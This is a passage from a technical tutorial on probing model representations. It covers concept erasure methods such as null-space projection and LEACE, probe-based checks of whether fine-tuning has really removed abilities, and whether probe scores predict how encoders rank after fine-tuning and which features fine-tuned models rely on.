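The 56% is also an average across people, and the vectors revealed a lot about a few of them but little about most. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten new classifiers labelled the same way. They found 946 among about 10,000, and the shared label was right for 776 of them, or 82%.

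### Erasing what a linear probe can find

Another approach leaves the encoder alone and edits its vectors afterwards. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. Apart from a constant, its score is w · x, where w is its list of weights and x is the vector.
2. Subtract the part of every vector that lies along w:

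   x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

The edited vectors x′ lie in the null space of w, the set of vectors x for which w · x is zero, so this classifier gives everyone the same score. The next step is to train another linear classifier on the edited vectors and remove its direction too. This repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the more common gender.

If the process runs to the end, it leaves the vectors *linearly guarded*, so no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than by guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to the GloVe vectors of words with male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They had expected this, since the method removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

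Each round also removes a dimension that may hold other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on the average vectors of the two groups, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines linear guardedness by loss instead of accuracy. A representation is guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as log loss or squared error. The paper proves that this holds exactly when all groups have the same mean vector.

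One direction of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average score over all women equals its score for the average of the women's vectors, and the same holds for men. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. So the predictor can't do better than it would if every woman's vector were replaced by the women's average and every man's by the men's average. If those two averages are the same, it can't do better than a predictor that ignores the vectors.

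LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal in one step. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their mean vectors, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the general formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − k(x) δ, where k(x) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

On average, k(x) is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting k(x)δ from each vector makes the two means equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that, of all affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) that equalise the means, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

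### Nonlinear readers and new data

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested how well probes could still predict an attribute after LEACE had erased it. They encoded celebrity photographs with four image encoders and erased one attribute at a time from the resulting vectors. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. LEACE guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence about new data. On photographs of people who weren't in that data, linear probes had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903.

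A little linear information remains because the means are estimated from a finite sample. According to He and colleagues, the squared gap left between the means grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so fitting the eraser on more data reduces it. The neural network succeeds because groups with equal means can still have different distributions.

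Suppose erasure leaves one number per customer, which is 0 for every woman and −1 or +1 equally often for men. Half of the customers are women. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from the number. But a neural network that computes its absolute value can identify every customer's gender. As with XOR, a linear rule such as "man if above 0.5" can still be right 75% of the time, because accuracy isn't one of the convex losses that the theorem covers.

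One response is to use nonlinear probes for the erasure too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes an iterative method that trains a neural network to predict the protected attribute, then uses its gradients to move each vector towards the network's decision boundary. The company would still have to test the result with new classifiers, because of what Elazar and Goldberg found.

### A linear reader can restore what erasure hid

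Although the company's message sorter is linear, linear erasure can fail if the sorter has more than two classes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*.

Take the same invented customers and a sorter with three folders, A, B and C. It calculates a linear score for each folder and picks the highest:

| Customer | Score for A: −2x − 1 | Score for B: 0 | Score for C: 2x − 1 | Folder |
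|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at x = −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | A |
| Woman at x = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | B |
| Man at x = 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | C |

Each score has the same average for men and women, as linear guardedness requires. But picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it puts all the women in B and all the men in A or C, so anyone who sees the folder knows the gender. The paper's example has four clusters in a plane, arranged in the XOR pattern, and a four-class sorter that identifies the cluster.

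Ravfogel and colleagues proved that when a classifier sorts vectors into two folders, the choice of folder can't reveal more about gender than the allowed predictors can extract from the vectors. A linear classifier with two outputs applies a threshold to a weighted sum. A second threshold that predicts gender from the folder either gives the same answer for every vector or splits the vectors as the first one did. Together, the two act as a single threshold on the original vectors. If the vectors are guarded against all such thresholds, the pair can't predict gender either.

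The proof requires guardedness against thresholds, which equal means don't provide. In the invented example, the means are equal, but a two-folder sorter that separates the customers at 0.5 puts only men in the upper folder. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version for accuracy. If half of the people are women and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε, then the difference between the shares of men and women in each folder, added over both folders, is at most 4ε. The best linear rule in the example beats guessing by 0.25, so the limit is 1. The sorter reaches this limit because the upper folder gets half of the men and none of the women, and the lower folder gets half of the men and all of the women, a difference of 0.5 in each folder.

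They tested the theory on BERT's vectors for short biographies, after removing gender with another linear method. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers to reveal gender through their choice of class, and those with four to eight classes recovered almost all of the gender information. They caution that classifiers trained for an ordinary task won't necessarily do this. The company should still test its own sorter by training a classifier to predict gender from the folders alone.

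### When the task itself is related to the attribute

Erasure can also equalise the overall means but leave differences within each class of the task. He et al. studied this in hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a sign that the patient has been treated. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

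After LEACE, the best classifier that saw only the vectors detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. The vectors still revealed something beyond the diagnosis, because when He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A hospital might miss this if it only compared 0.804 with the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give.

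LEACE is designed to stop only linear classifiers from detecting the tube, but it also made collapsed lungs harder to detect, especially for linear classifiers. A good linear score for collapsed lungs should be higher on average in patients with tubes, because more of them have collapsed lungs. Erasing the tube information makes the two groups' averages equal, so the score has to become less accurate or treat the groups differently. A linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with tubes than in those without. A neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

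He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the means within each diagnosis. The linear classifier recovered to 0.865, and tubes were no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767). By design, this version keeps any information about tubes that can be inferred from the diagnosis itself.

Gender may similarly be related to what customers write about. Before sharing its vectors, the company should train new linear and nonlinear classifiers on them, test the classifiers on customers whose data was not used to fit the eraser, and report the results separately for each message category.

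### Abilities that fine-tuning seems to delete

Developers also try to remove abilities from a model by training it further, which is called unlearning when the aim is to make the model forget. If the model stops showing the ability, a probe can help check whether anything is left.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they controlled. They pretrained a transformer on tasks involving artificial strings, such as counting how often the letter *a* appears, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

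In the versions with this shortcut, the models quickly became bad at counting *a*, especially if their pretraining had rarely included counting *b*. But in most settings, linear probes on the intermediate layers could still read the number of *a*'s. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved the model's own counting of *a*. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a small "wrapper" around the old ability. Probe accuracy dropped only when they used a higher learning rate on models whose pretraining had included very little counting of *b*.

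They then trained the models to count *a* again, a step they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had been trained on counting *b* often enough in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others took about 3,000. A comparison model that could count *b* well from the start took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a* perfectly, and did so only at the higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one of the three removal methods, the only one that lowered this share to that of a model never trained on twists.

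| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models with removed twists seem to relearn faster, but the samples may be very small. All but one of the percentages reported for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on 16 stories. The difference after 30 steps would then be nine or seven stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. In the models with removed twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

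Probes on the fine-tuned models' intermediate layers also detected twists in the stories. At the lower learning rate, none of the three methods had removed a meaningful amount of this information. But recognising a twist differs from writing one, so a high probe score doesn't prove that the model could easily start writing twists again. Measuring how easily the model relearns to write them is a more direct test.

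Relearning speed means little without a comparison model that never had the ability, because a capable model may learn a new skill quickly. An evaluator should probe both the treated model and the comparison model before retraining, then retrain them with the same data and learning rate. If the probe finds nothing in the treated model, but that model relearns much faster than the comparison, something useful survived that the probe couldn't extract. If both learn equally slowly, the removal has held up against that training method, though another method might still bring the ability back.

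## Predicting how well a model will do on a new task

The company also has to choose an encoder for the message sorter. It wants to rank the candidates by their probe scores instead of building a sorter on each one. How well this works depends on whether the company freezes the encoder or fine-tunes it.

### Frozen encoders

If a company plans to sort its messages with a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, a matching linear probe trained on those messages is that classifier, so its test score estimates how well the sorting will work.

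A forecast is harder when the probe scores come from a different task. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, using 26 image encoders trained on ImageNet without labels. They scored each encoder on ImageNet with linear probes, nearest neighbours and fine-tuning, then scored it again on eleven other datasets. They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

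When the new datasets contained new categories, such as species of birds, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet ranked the encoders in almost exactly the same order as nearest-neighbour accuracy on the new data (a correlation of 0.96). Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet predicted that order almost as well (0.95), but fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet was a much worse predictor (0.62). If the scores follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.96 puts two randomly chosen encoders in the right order about 91% of the time, compared with about 72% for a correlation of 0.62 and 50% for guessing. All these predictions were less reliable when the new images had the same categories as ImageNet but a different style.

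These correlations measure how similarly the tasks rank the encoders, not how accurate the encoders are. Accuracy on birds was sometimes far lower than on ImageNet, even though the ranking was similar. If the company needs a sorter with 95% accuracy, it can use probe scores from another task to choose an encoder, but it still has to label some messages to check whether the sorter reaches that accuracy.

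The comparison also depends on rescaling the vectors so that each coordinate has a similar spread. With rescaling, linear probes and nearest neighbours ranked the encoders almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). Without it, some encoders scored much lower, especially those trained to fill in hidden patches, while others, such as DINO, scored the same. A linear model can absorb the rescaling into its weights, so the company should rescale every candidate's vectors before comparing them.

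### Fine-tuning encoders of the same kind

Probes can also predict fine-tuned performance well if the encoders have a similar design and were trained the same way. In contrastive learning, an encoder learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures. When ResNet-50s are trained this way for between 50 and 3,200 passes through ImageNet, plotting their fine-tuned accuracy against their linear-probe accuracy gives almost a straight line.

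The relation is also close to linear for 13 contrastive ResNets of different depths, widths and layer designs. The table shows the smallest and the largest. Each linear probe used all the ImageNet labels, while fine-tuning used 1%, 10% or all of them.

| | Linear probe | Fine-tuned, 1% of labels | Fine-tuned, 10% | Fine-tuned, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest network | 71.7% | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
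| Largest network | 79.8% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| Difference in points | 8.1 | 17.0 | 11.7 | 6.8 |

A one-point lead on the linear probe therefore corresponds to a lead of about two points after fine-tuning with 1% of the labels, but less than one point with all of them. Among the thirteen networks, the linear probe predicts the wrong order after fine-tuning with all the labels for only three of the 78 pairs, and the probe scores within each of those three pairs differ by at most 1.1 points.

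That is a good record, but ranking the same networks by number of weights does nearly as well, with eight pairs wrong. Anyone testing a probe as a forecasting tool should include this comparison, because a network's size is easy to look up.

Differences in pretraining make the forecast less reliable. One comparison tested 18 ways of preparing a ResNet-50 or a similar network on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labels each. On many of the tasks, linear classifiers and fine-tuning produced quite different rankings of the 18 methods. The rankings agreed especially poorly on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and on tasks like counting objects or judging distance.

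One of these networks had learned to tell real pictures from generated ones as part of an image generator. With a linear classifier, it averaged 43.3%, ahead of two networks trained to work out how pieces of a picture fit together. After fine-tuning, both of those networks clearly outperformed it.

If the new task has plenty of labels, a large difference in probe scores can also disappear. On a dataset of car models, a linear classifier reached 50.3% with a contrastive ResNet-50 and 66.7% with one trained on ImageNet's labels. After fine-tuning, the two networks reached 91.3% and 92.1%. A network trained from random weights reached 91.4%, so pretraining of either kind hardly affected accuracy. On aircraft models, the contrastive network scored lower than the other pretrained network with a linear classifier (50.3% against 61.0%) but higher after fine-tuning (88.1% against 86.0%).

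### Masked autoencoders

The best-known reversal involves MAE, the masked autoencoder that gained so much from attention probes. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen et al., 2021) compared it with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and BEiT, which also learns by predicting hidden patches. All three used the same large vision transformer, and the scores are ImageNet accuracies.

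| Pretraining method | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 52.1% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |

A team that chose by linear probe would pick MoCo v3, the worst of the three after fine-tuning. BEiT scores 25 points lower than MoCo v3 on the probe but 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning, although BEiT also used a component trained on 250 million extra images. The same transformer reached 82.6% with no pretraining. MoCo v3 was also worse than MAE at locating objects in photographs. The fine-tuned MAE scored 53.3, while MoCo v3 scored 49.3, the same as a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels.

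Kaiming He and colleagues explain that MAE's features are strong but nonlinear. They tested this by fine-tuning only the last part of the network. In a version of MAE with a linear-probe accuracy of 73.5%, training just the last of its 24 transformer blocks raised accuracy to 81.0%. Training only the feedforward half of that block gave 79.1%, and full fine-tuning gave 84.9%. MAE outperformed MoCo v3 with just one block fine-tuned, so a little nonlinear processing was enough to extract information that a linear classifier couldn't use.

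They also changed MAE's settings one at a time and concluded that linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy are "largely uncorrelated". The clearest example is the decoder, a second network that rebuilds the picture during pretraining and is discarded afterwards. Giving it eight blocks instead of one raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a small decoder, the encoder's last layers have to specialise in rebuilding pixels, which lowers linear-probe accuracy, but fine-tuning can repurpose those layers.

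Across the 19 different settings in the MAE paper's tables, the correlation between probe and fine-tuned accuracy is about 0.5, so "largely uncorrelated" overstates the result. The correlation falls to about 0.35 without the setting that did worst after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned scores also cover a narrow range, from 82.8% to 85.4%, so small random differences between runs can weaken the correlation. Both scores rise as MAE grows from the base to the large to the huge model, from 68.0% to 75.8% to 76.6% on the probe and from 83.6% to 85.9% to 86.9% after fine-tuning. The probe fails mainly when used to compare MAE with other methods or to judge changes to MAE's pretraining.

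### How much is due to the architecture?

Many researchers concluded that the quality of networks trained to reconstruct their input is clear only after fine-tuning, and some stopped reporting linear probes for them. But when Marks and colleagues plotted fine-tuned accuracy against linear-probe accuracy for 26 encoders and fitted a line, every vision transformer was above it, meaning it did better after fine-tuning than expected from its probe score. Most reconstruction methods are recent and use transformers, so a difference between architectures could look like a difference between training methods.

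Two methods, DINO and MoCo v3, had both ResNet-50 and vision transformer versions. Neither method learns by reconstruction, yet for both, switching to the vision transformer moved the encoder from below the line to above it. Marks and colleagues concluded that the architecture explains most of the gap.

This is good evidence that architecture matters, but architecture can't explain the reversal between MAE and MoCo v3, because He and colleagues used the same transformer for both. It also can't explain why changing MAE's decoder changed the probe score by eight points but had almost no effect on the fine-tuned score. The ResNets that showed reversals on the 19 image tasks also had nearly the same architecture. A team comparing encoders should therefore be careful when either the architecture or the pretraining differs.

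Marks and colleagues also looked for the ImageNet score that best predicts which encoder will do well after fine-tuning on a new dataset. Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet was the best predictor. Linear probes and nearest neighbours also predicted better than fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, which was a weak predictor. Its rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets was 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles.

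They suggest that this is partly because the new datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them took about as many steps as fine-tuning on a tenth of it. Several encoders had almost the same accuracy after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet but differed a lot on other data. A test with fewer labels could still separate them. For the company this means that a trial run should use about as many labels as the real task will have. (A tenth of ImageNet is still about 128,000 pictures.)

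### Why fine-tuning breaks the link

A linear probe can only reweight the features it receives, while fine-tuning can change the features themselves. An encoder whose last layers are poorly suited to a task may need only small changes, as MAE does. Fine-tuning with many labels can also teach an encoder things it didn't learn in pretraining, which is why the network with random weights caught up on cars.

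Fine-tuning can also damage good features. Suppose an encoder turns two inputs, x₁ and x₂, into a single number:

h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

After pretraining, b₁ and b₂ are both 1. A linear reader multiplies h by a weight v. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ happens to always be zero in the training data.

A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and learns v = 1. Its predictions are right on the training data and stay right when x₂ starts to vary.

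Fine-tuning changes v, b₁ and b₂ together. Let v start at 0, as the weight of a new reader might. Since x₂ is always zero, the training data never affect b₂, which stays at 1. The other two weights grow until v × b₁ = 1. With small steps of gradient descent, v² and b₁² grow by the same amount, so b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1. These two equations give v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model now predicts

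x₁ + 0.79x₂

The fine-tuned model makes no mistakes on the training data, but it gets the contribution of x₂ wrong by 21% when x₂ varies. Fine-tuning changed one feature to match a half-trained reader but not the other, so the same reader no longer works for both. This is called feature distortion. Starting the reader at the linear probe's solution, v = 1, would have prevented it, because there would have been no error left to correct. Training the reader first and then fine-tuning the whole network can therefore preserve more of the pretrained features.

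Real networks have millions of weights and don't follow this example exactly, but they sometimes fail in the same way. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned image models did worse than linear probes on data that differed a lot from the training data. So the company could fine-tune on this month's messages, see accuracy rise on a test set from the same month, and still sort next year's messages worse than if it had kept the encoder frozen. The ranking of the encoders can also differ between this month's messages and next year's.

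### Three probe results for six language tasks

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tried to use probe accuracies to predict how well language encoders would score after fine-tuning.

They started with five pretrained encoders of 12 layers each: RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. Five models are too few to fit a statistical relation, so they made 20 damaged versions of the first four by training each further on scrambled Wikipedia text and saving a copy after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. They left XLNet out of this step because it already learns from reordered text.

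They probed every layer of the resulting 25 models for seven of the properties that Conneau and colleagues had used, including tense, the number of the subject, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. This gave 84 probe accuracies per model. They also fine-tuned every model on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Finally, they used linear regression to predict a model's fine-tuned score from its probe accuracies:

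predicted score = c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are three of the 84 accuracies. They tried every possible set of three and reported the best one for each task. As a baseline, they used random numbers in place of the accuracies. The measure of success was how much smaller the prediction error became:

error reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probes) / error with random numbers

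| Fine-tuning task | Error reduction with the best three probe results |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 41.7% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 47.6% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 72.6% |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 75.7% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 76.8% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 80.5% |

The method also takes little compute. Fine-tuning for the six tasks took about 30 hours on a GPU, while probing for all seven properties took 0.7 hours on a GPU and 1.3 hours on a CPU.

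#### How much of this could be luck?

There are 95,284 ways to choose three results out of 84 and only 25 models to predict, so some sets of three will fit well by chance. A fair baseline would generate 84 columns of random numbers and also keep the best three. The paper describes no such search. Its baseline uses three random columns, redrawn only to measure how much the error varies.

A rough calculation shows how much the search could contribute. Three columns of random numbers explain 3/24, or 12.5%, of the variance in 25 scores on average. About one set in 95,000 explains 70% or more. Going from 12.5% to 70% reduces the error by

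1 − √(0.30 / 0.875) ≈ 41%

The 95,284 sets share many columns, so the best of them would probably do a little worse than this. Zhu and colleagues also measured the error on models left out of the fit, which changes the exact figures. Still, the 42% for RTE is about what a search through random numbers might achieve, and the 48% for MRPC isn't far above it. The other four results are too large to explain this way.

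Zhu and colleagues excluded another set of probe results from their comparison because they had used all the data to choose it. But choosing the best three of 84 by their final score has the same flaw. Repeating the search inside each training set, then testing the chosen three on models not used to choose them, would avoid this.

The choice of probe results was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 examples per class instead of 1,200, only two of the 18 choices stayed the same, yet the average error reduction was slightly higher (67.9% against 65.8%). Many different sets of probe results evidently predict about equally well, so the selection of swapped words in layer 3, for example, doesn't show that they have a special connection to sentiment.

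They also reported results that need no search, using all 12 layers for a single property. Averaged over the six tasks, these reduced the error by 38% to 43%. That sounds respectable, but the baseline is very poor. If a regression fits p random features to n models, its expected squared error on a new model is

(1 + 1/n) (n − 2) / (n − p − 2)

times the variance of the scores. Their procedure trains on 20 models at a time. With 12 features, the formula gives 3.15, so the typical error is about 1.8 standard deviations. Someone who ignored the features and predicted the average score for every model would have an error of about one standard deviation, which is already a reduction of about 40%. On average, then, the single-property results are no better than predicting the mean. A few are much better, such as subject number for CoLA (78.6%) and tense for QQP (75.6%).

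#### Twenty-five models from five

The 25 models are also less varied than they appear, since 20 of them are damaged copies of four others. On QQP, RoBERTa and its copies all scored above 90%, while most other models scored around 80%. Any probe result that happens to separate RoBERTa and its copies from the other models would therefore predict QQP scores well, as long as the training set includes some of this group.

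Zhu and colleagues checked for this by trying to predict a model's origin from three probe results. The best accuracy was 8%, while always answering "RoBERTa" would give 24%. They concluded that the damage had made the copies sufficiently distinct. But a classifier with no useful information should score close to the guessing rate, so a score this far below it may be due to how the models were split into training and test sets. A more convincing check would fit the regression without RoBERTa and all its copies, then predict their scores.

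Damage also makes the prediction easier. Scrambled text lowers both probe accuracy and fine-tuned scores, so the two correlate across a wide range of quality. The company would be choosing among undamaged encoders, which differ less. The experiment shows that probes can help detect a damaged model with little compute, but it provides little evidence about whether they can pick the best of five good ones.

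Zhu and colleagues originally trained seven kinds of classifier for each property and kept the most accurate as the probe. Using the same small neural network everywhere gave slightly better predictions (an average error reduction of 69.5% against 67.2%), perhaps because it made the scores of different models easier to compare.

### Following a language model during training

Developers of large language models want to know during training whether a model is getting better at mathematics or programming, but testing it means generating thousands of long answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the test results without generating any answers.

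The main experiments used saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The model wrote eight answers to each question in a benchmark, and the probe learned to predict the share that were correct from the model's internal vectors for the question alone. The probe's AUROC measures how well it separates questions that the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Predictor | Average AUROC on six benchmarks |
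|---|---|
| The model's loss on the text | 0.580 |
| Linear probe | 0.581 |
| Small transformer that reads all layers | 0.789 |

Linear probes barely beat guessing on average. They were useful on a set of reasoning puzzles, where they scored 0.73, but they scored only 0.50 and 0.47 on two sets of mathematics problems. Orgad and colleagues found that linear probes often detected wrong answers well, but their probes used the model's vectors at the answer itself. The probes here have to predict success before the model has written anything.

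The small transformer has one layer for each layer of the language model. At each layer, it adds a linear summary of the language model's vectors to its own, so it can use changes in the representation across layers. The first 16 of the 32 layers were almost enough (0.773), but the first eight gave only 0.701. The probe is itself a fairly powerful network, so its success doesn't show that the information is easy to extract.

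A probe used during training must also work on later versions of the model. The small transformer probe, trained on the version from step 200,000, had an AUROC of 0.751 on the final version. On another language model, Apertus 8B, a probe trained on the version from step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.743 on the version from step 2,627,000. Once trained, the probe takes about 3 minutes per version instead of 47, but training it requires a full round of generated answers.

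Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between hidden states and correct answers hardly changes during training. A simpler explanation may be that some questions are harder than others for every version of the model. A probe that has learned to recognise hard questions would keep a good AUROC without detecting any improvement in the model. One could test this by training a predictor on the text of the questions alone and comparing its AUROC with the probe's.

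Their own experiment gives a reason to take this seriously. They damaged models by adding random noise to the weights, then compared each model's real average score with the score the probe predicted.

| Model | Real score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The real score fell by almost 21 points, while the predicted score fell by 6. The AUROC on the most damaged model was still 0.76 because the probe could still distinguish relatively hard questions from easier ones. The probe has some value for detecting serious damage, since its predicted score also fell. But a developer who relied on it to measure the damage would have underestimated it by more than two thirds.

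Testing the model on a small random sample of questions may be a better way to estimate its average score than using the probe. The six benchmarks together have about 17,500 test questions. Generating answers to a sixteenth of them should take roughly as long as running the probe, and would give the average with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The probe is more useful for predicting which individual questions a model will get wrong.

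### Scores that need no probe training

Some researchers rank encoders with formulas instead of training probes in the usual way. LogME fits a Bayesian linear model to the stored vectors and reports the logarithm of its evidence, the quantity Immer and colleagues used to compare probes. It needs the task's labels but no search over training settings. LiDAR doesn't need the task's labels. It compares how much the vectors differ between pictures with how much they differ between altered copies of the same picture, then estimates how many independent directions separate the pictures. Both scores can quickly narrow a long list of encoders, but they describe each encoder before fine-tuning. LiDAR also gives an encoder the same score for every task, so it can't show that one encoder is better for predicting tense and another for predicting topics.

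### When to trust a ranking made by probes

The company can trust a ranking from probes if the encoder will stay frozen, the probes match its sorter and use its own messages, and the differences in score are larger than the margin of error. A ranking from another task is a reasonable guide if the categories differ but the data is similar. Relying on it is riskier if the writing style changes, for example from novels to hastily typed complaints.

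If the company will fine-tune the encoder, the ranking is most reliable among versions of the same encoder that differ in size or length of training. Even among these versions, the company should treat a difference of about a point as a tie and check whether the probe predicts anything that model size doesn't.

For encoders with different architectures or pretraining, the company can discard candidates that do badly with every probe family, including attention probes. A poor linear probe score alone isn't enough reason to discard a candidate, since it would have ruled out BEiT. The company should then fine-tune the remaining candidates briefly, with about as many labels as the real task will have. If that takes too much compute, it can train only the last block of each, which was enough to put MAE ahead of MoCo v3.

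Whichever method it uses, the company should also compare the finalists on messages set aside from a later month, or from a group of customers who don't appear in the training data. If one encoder does better on familiar messages and another on the new ones, the company has to decide which kind the sorter will mostly receive.

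## Predicting which features a fine-tuned model will rely on

Even if a probe can decode tense from the encoder, the company's fine-tuned sorter may not use tense when the word "refund" is enough to identify most past problems in the training data. It would then misfile "I don't want a refund, the app is still crashing" as a past problem.

The best-known example of a fine-tuned model failing to use information that probes can extract is BERT. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied a version fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence entails another. The model judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes on BERT can identify who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. The training data didn't justify the mistake either, since 10% of the pairs with complete word overlap were not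 entailments.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to explain why a model would use the less reliable of two features when both are extractable. They hypothesized that which feature the model uses depends on how easy each is to extract and on how much evidence the training data contain against the less reliable one.

### Ease and evidence

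The target feature is the one that determines the correct label, such as the tense of the main verb in the company's messages. The spurious feature merely tends to accompany it in training, like the word "refund". Together they divide the messages into four groups:

| | Contains "refund" | No "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Past problem | both | target only |
| Ongoing problem | spurious only | neither |

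If the training data contain only the "both" and "neither" groups, a sorter that looks for "refund" makes no mistakes. Every spurious-only message is a counterexample to that rule, so Lovering and colleagues measure the evidence as

spurious-only rate = spurious-only examples / all training examples

They measure ease by codelength, which is shorter for features that are easier to learn. With MDL(s) for the spurious feature and MDL(t) for the target,

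relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to learn than the spurious feature.

The researchers first tested the idea on sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. They replaced between 0% and 50% of these sequences with counterexamples.

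| Target feature | MDL(s), kilobits | MDL(t), kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | about 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Some two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 398 | 0.001 |

When the target was a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the target was equality of the first and last numbers, it still failed even when a large share of the training sequences were counterexamples. No target has a ratio between 0.002 and 1.26, so this experiment compares only extremes. The two longest codelengths are also rough. The classifiers overfitted when they had few examples, which pushed both codelengths above the 200 kilobits needed to send the labels without a classifier.

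### Twenty language datasets

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. Their target features came from three rules of grammar, including the rule that a verb must agree with its subject even when another noun stands between them. The spurious features included the sentence's length, its tense, particular words, and whether a noun was singular. Combining target and spurious features gave 20 datasets, each with 2,000 training sentences before the researchers added counterexamples.

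For each dataset, they looked for the lowest spurious-only rate at which the fine-tuned model had an almost perfect F-score (above 0.99). They then calculated the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability. A negative correlation means a model needs fewer counterexamples when the target is relatively easy to extract.

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
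| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network on GloVe vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

In the pairs where the target was clearly easier than the spurious feature, T5, a language model that generates text, learned to use the target without seeing any counterexamples. The result for the recurrent network is harder to interpret because the network could learn the target on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

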